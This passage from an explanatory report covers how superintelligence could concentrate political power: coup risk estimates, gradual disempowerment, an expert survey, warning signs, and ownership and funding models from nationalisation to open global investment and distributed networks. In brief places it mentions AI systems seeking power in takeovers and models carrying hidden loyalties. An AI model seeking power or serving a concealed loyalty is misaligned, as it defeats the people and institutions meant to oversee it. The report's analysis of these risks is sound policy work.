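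The 23% is one person's judgement. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small differences in such inputs change the result a lot. If a route has three steps and someone gives each a 50% chance, the whole route has a 12.5% chance. At 60% per step it has a 22% chance, and at 40% it has 6%. The post gives wide ranges.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people keep it obedient. Someone who gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens, would lower the estimate to about 9% (0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5). That figure excludes whatever might happen if the AI did not obey.

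The estimate is also about control of the whole world, so a coup in one country wouldn't be enough. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the forum post that introduced their report, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country that leads in AI and expand from there. The new ruler would face foreign nuclear weapons, so if nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, world control is much less likely than a national coup.

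The estimate still helps show which actors to watch. It ranks heads of government above company leaders for reasons that outsiders can check, such as who commands the police, and that ranking could be right even if the true total were 5% or 50%.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose political power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, an organisation that keeps relying on people loses out to one that doesn't, even if nobody involved wants power.

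In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, so the government had a strong interest in keeping people employed and reasonably prosperous. If AI replaced most paid work and taxes on a few AI companies came to fund half of the federal budget, the government would have more to fear from one of those companies moving abroad than from a general strike. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens.

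In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible outcome in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. In this scenario, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe, while most people are getting richer and don't mind.

A coup happens at an identifiable time and usually breaks a law, so courts can rule on it and soldiers can refuse to take part. In Hadshar's scenario, every donation, contract and friendly news channel could be legal. Rules on lobbying, media ownership and taxes might help prevent that scenario, but splitting up military command would not.

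The two ideas can also lead to different outcomes. Hadshar's oligarchs are a small group with real control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could leave nobody in charge, because company heads and ministers would be under the same pressure as everyone else to hand decisions to AI. That would be a disaster for most people, but it wouldn't meet the definition Stead and Hobbs use, which requires a single actor or small group to hold the power.

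*How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) describes how democracies from ancient Greece to New Deal America contained the very rich. In 1935, for example, Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies that controlled most of the private electricity industry. But those companies still needed workers, and the politicians who opposed them needed those workers' votes. Voters have the most leverage before AI replaces most of them at work, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies will use their growing wealth in that period to influence policy and public opinion.

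Gradual loss could also make a coup easier. Citizens who no longer pay most of the taxes or do most of the work have less to threaten a would-be dictator with.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

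The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. On most questions the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Besides the $100 billion loss mentioned earlier, catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or global democratic collapse.

On average, the experts estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The estimate fell to 11% with practical and affordable safeguards. Power centralisation was among the three biggest worries of 23.5% of the experts, behind only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

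Safeguards seemed to reduce the risk from power centralisation less than some other risks, such as competition between developers, which fell from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues caution that their study design can't show why some risks fell more than others.

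These numbers are weak evidence about coups in particular, because the survey put power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits in one category. An expert worried about monopoly profits and one worried about a dictator would have answered the same question. Some of the experts also volunteered for the survey, and they may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. The 18% also can't be used to check the 23% from November, which is about permanent control by a tiny group and covers a much longer period. The survey does show that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought.

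### Why the existing checks might hold

South Korea's legislature, court and soldiers all did their jobs in 2024. In 2023, Polish voters gave the opposition a majority after eight years in which the ruling party had taken over the public broadcaster and filled the constitutional court with its own choices. A president allied with that party then blocked many of the new government's reforms, so the party kept part of its advantage, but voters had still been able to remove it from government. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people lack this protection because they live in countries without free and fair elections.

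Replacing people would also take time, during which they could refuse to cooperate. A coup leader whose army was one-tenth robots would still need the other nine-tenths to stand aside. The judges, governors, generals and company heads who would lose from a coup have good reason to object early. Forethought adds that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance came up. Modest safeguards could stop these people, even if a determined leader could remove the safeguards.

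Suppliers' contract terms are a less secure safeguard than Forethought hoped. It counted them among the rules that a government can't change by itself, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed that a government can punish a supplier for its terms and buy elsewhere.

Gunitsky, writing about an article he published with the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives another reason to doubt that dictatorship could be automated. The ruler would need engineers to maintain the AI, but couldn't judge their work, and they would decide which warnings reached him. Gunitsky compares the engineers to the Praetorian Guard, who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Russia already treats such people carefully, and exempted IT workers from the mobilisation Vladimir Putin ordered in September 2022. Most autocracies would also have to rent frontier AI from abroad, so a foreign government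 could cut them off.

This is a good argument about the next few years, but it weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work, which is already happening at the leading companies. Gunitsky assumes that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who told him they soon would. A leader in the United States also wouldn't be constrained by foreign suppliers, because the suppliers are in the United States.

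Surveillance systems also make mistakes. Imagine a country of 50 million people in which 5,000 are organising serious opposition. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will flag about 4,500 organisers and 500,000 harmless people. Arresting them all would make the police a lot of enemies, but setting a stricter standard would miss more organisers. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think better engineering won't remove it.

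They expect it to produce sudden swings between harshness and retreat, and give China's pandemic controls as an example. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for almost three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not explain all of the change. More importantly, false arrests harm a government only while it needs the people it has angered, so a ruler with loyal robots and automated factories could tolerate many more of them.

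Opponents can use AI as well. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. That balance depends on both sides having similar AI. The government would quickly gain the advantage if its systems were a year or more ahead of anything the public could use.

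All these checks are therefore strongest now. They work well against a leader who needs other people's cooperation, and they might stay mostly intact if government is automated slowly or only in part. They seem much weaker against a head of government who already has lawful authority, controls the best AI and has spent several years using it to replace officials and soldiers.

### Signs that power is becoming irreversible

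A simple exercise is to list everyone who would have to act to remove a leader, such as judges, legislators, officers, election staff and voters. For each group, an observer can ask whether the leader still needs them, and whether they could organise without the leader finding out. These signs would suggest that the list is getting shorter:

1. Fewer people have to agree to the use of force. If a handful of officials could send armed machines into a parliament, and nobody outside the chain of command could stop them, soldiers' loyalty would no longer protect it.
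2. Government AI has to obey a person ahead of the law. Contracts and published rules for how a model should behave may reveal this. If the government keeps those rules secret, legislators should ask why.
3. One company supplies most of the AI in the army and the civil service. A hidden loyalty or a serious weakness in its models could then affect everything at once.
4. Overseers have much worse AI than the people they oversee. Cotra expects auditors and police increasingly to need AI to deal with other people's AI. A court or legislature using year-old models might be unable to check what it was told.
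5. The government gets most of its money from a few AI companies, and ordinary people's taxes hardly matter to it.
6. The leader stops losing. It is worth asking when a court, legislature or election last forced the leader to do something unwelcome, and how long it took the leader to comply.
7. Temporary powers become permanent, or the leader changes the rules for choosing judges, running elections or removing the leader.

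Some of these signs have innocent explanations. An army may automate because its enemies are doing so, and a government may choose one supplier because its AI is the best. It may also be unclear who is really in charge, since, according to one objection in *New 80k problem profile*, most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power. Several signs together would be much more worrying than one alone, especially if the leader was also defying court orders.

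They also differ in how easily a later government could undo them. It could cancel a contract or repeal an emergency law within weeks. If its predecessor had dismissed most of the army, training a new one would take years, and whoever commanded the machines would have to allow it.

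## Comparing arrangements for owning and funding superintelligence

One way to try to keep superintelligence out of a few people's hands is to change who owns it. Governments could leave the AI companies as they are, nationalise them, open them to investors around the world, put some of their shares into a public wealth fund (a state-held portfolio whose returns go to the public), or start a joint project with other countries. Four questions help compare these options: who would profit, who would decide, who could seize the project, and whether anyone could set up the arrangement in time.

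| | Who profits | Who decides | Who could seize it | Could it happen in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies as now | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Mostly founders; at OpenAI, a non-profit board | The host government | It already exists |
| National project | One state, and perhaps its citizens | That state's executive | Whoever controls the executive | Quickly in an emergency, otherwise slowly |
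| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide, and the host through taxes | Holders of voting shares, under the host's rules | The host government, at a deliberately high cost | Partly exists |
| Public wealth fund | One country's citizens, alongside other shareholders | The fund's managers, if its shares carry votes | The government that appoints the managers | Needs a law or the companies' consent |
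| Joint international project | Member states | Member states | The country that hosts the data centres | Probably years |

### A national project

One argument for nationalisation is that voters can remove a president but not the founders of an AI company. A single national project could also slow down for safety without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it.

Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts a half stake in the largest American AI companies at about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The US Constitution requires fair payment for property that the government takes, so confiscating the companies without payment would probably lead to a lawsuit.

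Nationalisation would also represent only a small minority of humanity. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the United States has 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its output. An American project would therefore exclude 95.8% of the world's population even if it stayed under democratic control, and a coup could end that control.

Governments can direct a company closely without owning it. The United States owns no stake in most of its big weapons makers, such as Lockheed Martin, but it is their main customer. It also vets their staff, restricts their exports, stations officials in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. Nationalising an AI company might therefore give the government less new power than expected, while removing the company's ability to refuse. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms and sue,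 whereas in a national project the same dispute would be between an official and their superior.

### How open global investment would work

Bostrom proposes instead that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly transformative AI. The companies would sell shares to investors all over the world and follow rules set by the government of the country where they are based. That government would promise not to take them over. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this model, so the proposal is partly an argument against moving further away from it.

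The paper describes an imaginary American company called AGI Corp, with three classes of shares. All three earn profits, but Class A shares have one vote each, Class B ten and Class C 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A. Classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and some Class C shares could go to the founders. The United States might also offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports.

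Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. But if 98% of AGI Corp's shares were Class A, 1% were Class B and 1% were Class C, the Class C holders would own 1% of the company and have 90% of the votes. Open investment can therefore produce a company with many owners and very few people in charge, much like today's Anthropic.

Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. At its listing price, 20% of Anthropic would cost more than $200 billion. China could afford this, but most countries couldn't. Bostrom suggests that wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

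A country with a stake in the leading project might have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom admits that a stake is certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects today, but thinks it might make them less desperate. The effect would probably be small if they feared military domination, since a dominant United States could ignore a Chinese fund's 20% stake.

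### Protecting the company from its own government

Foreigners would invest much less if they expected the host government to seize the company. Bostrom suggests several protections:

- Political leaders could promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties.
- The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries.
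- It could put data centres and copies of its models abroad, so that its government couldn't capture everything at once.
- Influential people in many countries could own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.
- Foreign governments could hold keys that keep the data centres running.

Under the last of these, nine countries might each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down if fewer than four messages arrived. It would take any six countries withholding their messages to stop the company, which they could do if the United States broke its promises.

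These protections have drawbacks. Storing copies of a model in more places makes it easier to steal. A foreign off switch would also be very hard to reconcile with Trump's June 2026 memorandum, because the Pentagon refuses to let American suppliers disable its AI and would be very unlikely to let foreign governments do so.

Regulation can also come close to seizure, because foreign shareholders can lose access to a company's AI while keeping all their property rights. In Bostrom's model, the host government can still ban a product or stop development until a company meets safety standards. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off foreign users, including those in Singapore and Qatar, whose state funds had invested in the company the year before.

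If progress were very fast, ordinary regulation would be too slow, so Bostrom expects that the company and government would need regular high-level meetings, an oversight board or even a formal partnership. Much would then depend on the judgement of the people in key jobs, and the company might become hard to tell apart from a national project.

### One company or several

The paper takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Under a single-company arrangement, the government could subsidise that company, restrict competitors' access to chips, and waive competition law so that the company could buy those competitors.

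The main reason to prefer that a single company develop superintelligence is safety. A developer well ahead of everyone else could pause to test its AI with less risk of losing the race than one with close rivals. Its refusal to build something harmful would also be more effective, because no competitor would build it instead. However, having several companies would keep prices lower, and investors who didn't know which would win could buy shares in all of them.

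A government could make its AI companies pause without merging them, by ordering them all to stop at the same time. That would require good monitoring, but so would stopping competitors from operating without a licence. Neither approach would stop projects in other countries. For anyone mainly worried about concentrated power, several companies look clearly better than one, because taking over or corrupting one of them would not be enough.

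### The inequality calculation

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that open investment would be more equal than an American national project. Calculating the Gini for the national project involves ranking everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest and adding up their shares in that order. The total stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, who aren't American, then rises in a straight line to 100%, assuming all Americans have equal shares.

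The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under this curve. Here the area is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini is 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

For open investment, Bostrom starts from the Gini coefficient for world wealth, about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth overall (the richest 1% of Americans own about 35% of wealth but 54% of listed shares), so Bostrom estimates a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

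That makes open investment somewhat more equal, but the gap is small and the second number is a rough guess. The wealth figures also cover only adults, while the 4.2% includes children. Counting only adults in both cases would lower the national project's Gini to about 0.95.

The two arrangements also favour different people. A poor American who owns no stocks would do much better from an equal national share than from open investment. A German with a pension would do better from open investment. A farmer in Congo with no savings would get nothing directly from either, though Bostrom adds that governments around the world could tax their shareholders and spend the money on public services.

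The biggest problem is that the calculation treats a share of the money as a share of the influence. Suppose a company's founders have 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's do, and everyone else's votes are distributed as unequally as world share ownership, with a Gini of 0.91. The Gini for votes is then 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955, which is almost exactly the same as for the national project. Even this understates the founders' power, because 50.1% is enough to win every ordinary vote.

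Ordinary shares don't guarantee influence either. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives who act for many people, but people with pensions often can't choose their fund manager, let alone vote one out.

The calculation is a good argument against the claim that American nationalisation is fair to the whole world, but it provides little evidence that open investment would spread power.

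### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, proposed the plan that would redistribute the most votes. In his June 2026 article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he asked for voting shares and equal representation on company boards. The bill followed on 18 June.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the government half of any company that earned more than $200 million a year from AI, through a one-time tax paid in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but those shares would represent half as much of the company. The company would also owe the government more stock whenever it issued shares later, including to employees.

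The bill covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and also AI data centres, chips and advanced robotics. It would apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. Covered companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Google would have to split off its AI work and SpaceX would have to separate from xAI. The rules also bar companies in other lines of business from holding an AI company, which, read literally, might force Amazon to give up its Anthropic shares.

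A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Its aims would include public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition and financial solvency, and its directors could put these aims ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use its stakes to coordinate competing companies.

The fund would receive half of every class of share, which matters a great deal at companies with special founder shares. Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second copy of its founders' share. The fund would then hold half of the general vote, and the founders would hold about 25% instead of 50.1%, plus any votes from their ordinary shares. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would win most contested votes because many small shareholders don't vote.

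The money is less certain than the votes. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, which on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. But Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from company dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the government's half to be $350 billion. That total is more than 40 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies weren't profitable.

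A fund that can't sell its holdings also depends on one industry. Alaska's fund, which Sanders gives as a model, began with oil money, and even its payments fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If the AI companies' value halved, the $1,000 would become $500.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that taking half of a company, whatever Congress calls it, is a seizure without payment.

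### Trump's interest and OpenAI's offer

President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, but wants companies to hand them over voluntarily. In June he told reporters about concepts where "pieces could be given to the American public". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred to put the stakes in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

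In February 2025, before anyone connected the idea with AI, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that no such fund exists and that a president can't create one by order (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The company later published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early.

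The arrangement might have extended to Anthropic, Google and Meta, but an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*). Dario Amodei has written more about taxing AI companies and giving people capital accounts.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth a lot to the government but little to each citizen. If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, the stake would be worth $150 billion, or about $440 per American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $22 a year. The stake would also give the government little control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. In return, OpenAI might get a government that wanted it to succeed.

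It is also unclear how voluntary such a gift would be. The same government decides whether a company can export its models and has already persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. A company might give up 5% to stay on good terms with the government, and its competitors might then feel they had to do the same.

### Objections from left and right

Critics on both sides argue that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have a reason to protect them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public ownership would encourage the government to weaken regulation, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers, though it doesn't oppose public ownership outright. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's Nvidia stake would double too.

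On the right, American Action Forum expects that if the government owned AI companies, it would protect established companies against new ones, and Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears the government would never let them fail. DeHaven says the government can't regulate neutrally as an owner, since it already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them.

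This objection is serious for a 50% stake and fairly weak for a 5% one. The United States already gains when AI companies do well, because its 21% tax on corporate profits works rather like a non-voting share in every profitable company. Adding a 50% stake would nearly triple its financial interest. Share prices also fall immediately on bad news, so an official who proposed a strict safety rule could be blamed the same day for the drop in the fund's value.

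Another complaint is that a government stake would bail out companies that lose money (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The complaint doesn't apply to Sanders's bill, because the government would pay nothing for its shares. The bill also forbids using the fund to save a failing AI company. Congress could still save one with other money, and would be more tempted to if millions of people were expecting a payment.

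The president might be able to control the government's votes. The president would choose all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Federal Trade Commission has a rule with the same wording, but Trump dismissed two of its members in March 2025 without giving any of those reasons. A president who could dismiss these commissioners in the same way would gain half the votes in every large American AI company.

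Supporters of public equity on the left think going without it would be worse. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They note that governments in many other countries own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. They also criticise Trump's deals for being made with little or no public discussion.

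In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complains that all these plans leave the shares with the government. Congress could instead give shares directly to citizens, which would keep the voting rights away from the president. But Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling large companies. Rules against selling the shares would help prevent this, though millions of small shareholders would still struggle to outvote a founder.

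### Where the plans stand after the November elections

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves its chances of getting a hearing. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and Trump has shown interest only in voluntary stakes.

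Democrats also disagree about government shareholding in general. Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reports that Jennifer Granholm, a former energy secretary, favours taking "a little bit of an ownership slice" in some companies for security or competitiveness. Senator Chris Van Hollen is open to stakes but wants more transparency. Representative Sean Casten calls buying shares in public companies dangerous, partly because he can't see how a future president could sell the government's Intel stake without wrecking the share price. The debate is mostly about energy and manufacturing, so Democrats who favour such stakes haven't necessarily endorsed the government taking half of Anthropic.

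Trump's plan is no further along, and the White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. His administration has announced almost 50 deals involving government ownership or similar arrangements, worth more than $30 billion, and the new Congress will probably investigate some of them. A small government stake in an AI company would fit this pattern, and the president could negotiate one with a willing company much faster than Congress could pass the Sanders bill.

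Public opinion may push politicians further. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, reports a September poll in which far more Democratic voters supported than opposed public ownership and operation of AI. It also reports that Sanders's plan was popular across the political spectrum in June. Such support might weaken once opponents started talking about pensions that hold AI shares.

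Open global investment has advanced without anyone adopting it as a policy. Anthropic and xAI were private when Bostrom wrote the paper, but stock market investors can now buy shares in both, xAI as part of SpaceX. However, their founders still control most of the votes, and the American government has become more willing to interfere with foreign users, so the protections Bostrom wanted have lagged behind the share sales.

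### Projects on the model of CERN or Intelsat

Governments could also build advanced AI together, as they did with CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's member states pay for it, and each has one vote on its council. A "CERN for AGI" would probably be fairer to other countries than an American project, and great powers might find it easier to accept.

Bostrom has doubts because governments would have to provide enormous sums, existing AI companies would probably resist, and the project might move too slowly to compete with them. The Large Hadron Collider took almost 14 years from approval to its first beam. Secrecy would also be difficult. Unlike CERN, whose physicists want to publish their results, the laboratory would have to keep its international staff from taking dangerous models or methods home.

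The other model is Intelsat, which built a worldwide network of communications satellites starting in the 1960s. Its member countries were shareholders who earned a return, and their votes mostly depended on how much they invested in and used the system. The rules also protected smaller members, for example by giving each country one vote in one of the two governing bodies and requiring large majorities for some decisions. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost influence to other members.

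Intelsat is better evidence than CERN that governments can move quickly. They signed a temporary agreement in August 1964, and the first satellite was in orbit by the following April. They didn't sign the permanent terms until 1971. Governments could similarly start an AI project under temporary American leadership and share control later. But if the project built superintelligence before then, the United States might no longer have a reason to share it. In the 1960s, the United States needed other countries' ground stations and customers. For AI, it still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, so the Netherlands and Taiwan would do best to insist on permanent terms early.

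An Intelsat for AI might seem more legitimate to other governments than open global investment, and those governments could more easily avoid American taxes on their share of the profits. Private companies could still take part, just as Intelsat hired contractors to do much of its work. Bostrom's main argument for open global investment is that private owners make seizure less likely, because powerful people defend their own investments.

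Neither model would end competition by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat. A joint AI project would have rivals too unless the United States, China and others also agreed to stop their own companies and laboratories from competing with it, which looks very unlikely at present. If they became willing to do that, they might also accept a single company with shareholders from every country.

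### Profit-sharing pledges and combinations

A company can also share its profits without changing its owners. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a substantial fraction of world output. Companies give up little by making this promise now, because none is close to earning that much.

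If 10% of the profits went equally to everyone on Earth and shareholders kept the rest, the Gini coefficient for the profits would fall from 0.91 to 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. That drop is larger than the difference between American nationalisation and open investment. Bostrom notes that if superintelligence made its owners astronomically rich, even one slightly generous owner could provide for everyone. But people may not want to rely on that generosity, and many care about their relative position as well as their comfort.

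Pledges are also unreliable if no one can enforce them. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' profits, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause would be safer in a contract that outsiders could enforce, but it still wouldn't give them any control over the AI.

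Several of these arrangements can be combined. A country's public fund could buy shares under open global investment, and so could other countries' funds. Norway's fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Any private company could adopt a windfall clause, and international safety rules could apply to every arrangement.

Full nationalisation can't be combined with open investment, because the government would have to buy out or expropriate the foreign owners. Sanders's bill would allow foreigners to keep investing, but a government that had just taken half their property would struggle to convince them that it would never take the rest.

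Combining several listed companies, public funds from many countries and an enforceable profit pledge would spread the money quite widely. Spreading control would also require founders to give up their special votes. They could agree to do this after a fixed number of years, or when their AI reached a certain level of capability, but they have little reason to offer it once they are ahead. Among the current American plans, only Sanders's bill would force them to give up votes, and it would give half of all votes to presidential appointees.

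## Building AI as a distributed network: what can be spread out today

The ownership plans described so far would change who holds shares in an AI project, but one organisation would still run it. In the kind of distributed AI network Goertzel wants, many independent parties would share the training, running, ownership or governance. Parts of such a network already exist, but nobody has yet distributed every part of a powerful AI system at once.

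### The layers of a network

"Distributed" can refer to at least seven different layers:

| Layer | It is spread out if | Who might still be in control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Many parties own the hardware | The company that makes the chips |
| Training | Many sites train one model together | Whoever decides which sites can join |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Anyone can download them, or each party holds only a part | Whoever trains the next version |
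| Running the model | Many parties run copies on their own machines | The cloud company that rents out the machines |
| Cooperating agents | Agents with different owners work together | The developer of the model they all use |
| Ownership | Many people hold shares or tokens | A few large holders |
| Rules | Participants vote on changes | Whoever can change the software |

A system can be spread out in one layer and centralised in another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States while running the whole process itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this kind of training from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control.

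Large companies might split up training to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be divided among a dozen sites, since that much power is hard to find in one place. According to the paper, however, developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Marin, an open research project, has nearly the opposite arrangement. It publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the compute for its largest model was a gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Lori Huang. Very few people could afford to repeat the training, even with everything Marin publishes.

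Governments can supply the chips instead. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. Public ownership of the computers doesn't by itself give the public any rights over the model.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model such as Kimi, but releasing the weights doesn't distribute the training. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB, and a high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 GB of memory, so a university could run such a model but most households couldn't.

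### How SingularityNET works

In the late 1990s, well before blockchains existed, Goertzel's Webmind project tried to run AI as many software agents spread across the internet. The technology of the time wasn't good enough, and his next system was more centralised. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) write that he wanted decentralised control to keep early AGI out of the hands of centralised organisations with narrow goals.

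SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017, lets independent AI services find, pay and call one another. Suppose a program that summarises foreign news needs a translator:

1. The owner of a translation service lists it in a public registry, with a price and instructions for using it. The registry is on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite.
2. The news program searches the registry and chooses the service.
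3. The news program's owner deposits some tokens, the network's digital currency, in an escrow contract. This is a program on the blockchain that holds the money until the translator claims it.
4. With each request, the news program sends a signed promise to pay a little more from the deposit. The translator checks the signature and does the work.
5. The translator's owner eventually presents the latest promise to the contract and collects the whole amount, which avoids paying a blockchain fee for every sentence.

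The translation runs on an ordinary server that the translator's owner chooses, and the blockchain handles only the listing and payment. QuickNode, a blockchain services company, also lists a specialised language among SingularityNET's tools for getting AI agents to work together.

Participants are supposed to govern the network too. Token holders have voted on major changes, including a 2024 merger of SingularityNET's token with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. If votes are proportional to tokens, someone with a million tokens has as much voting power as a thousand people with a thousand each.

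Little public information exists on how concentrated SingularityNET's votes are. Blockchains show the balance of every account, but not how many tokens each person owns, because one person can have many accounts and a currency exchange can hold the tokens of thousands of customers in a single account. Measuring the concentration of votes would require knowing who controls the largest accounts and which of those accounts vote.

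### Hyperon, and how much people use it

SingularityNET could in principle connect any AI services, while OpenCog Hyperon is Goertzel's design for the AI itself. Its centre is the Atomspace, a huge graph of linked facts, goals and programs that can be spread over many machines. Several kinds of AI read and write the same graph. For example, a neural network might recognise a guard dog in a picture, a logic program might work out that the dog could bite, and an evolutionary program might try hundreds of routes around it.

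Hyperon's methods share unfinished work, so one can help when another gets stuck. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) calls this "cognitive synergy". Hyperon also has its own programming language, MeTTa, which should eventually let the system inspect and improve its own code.

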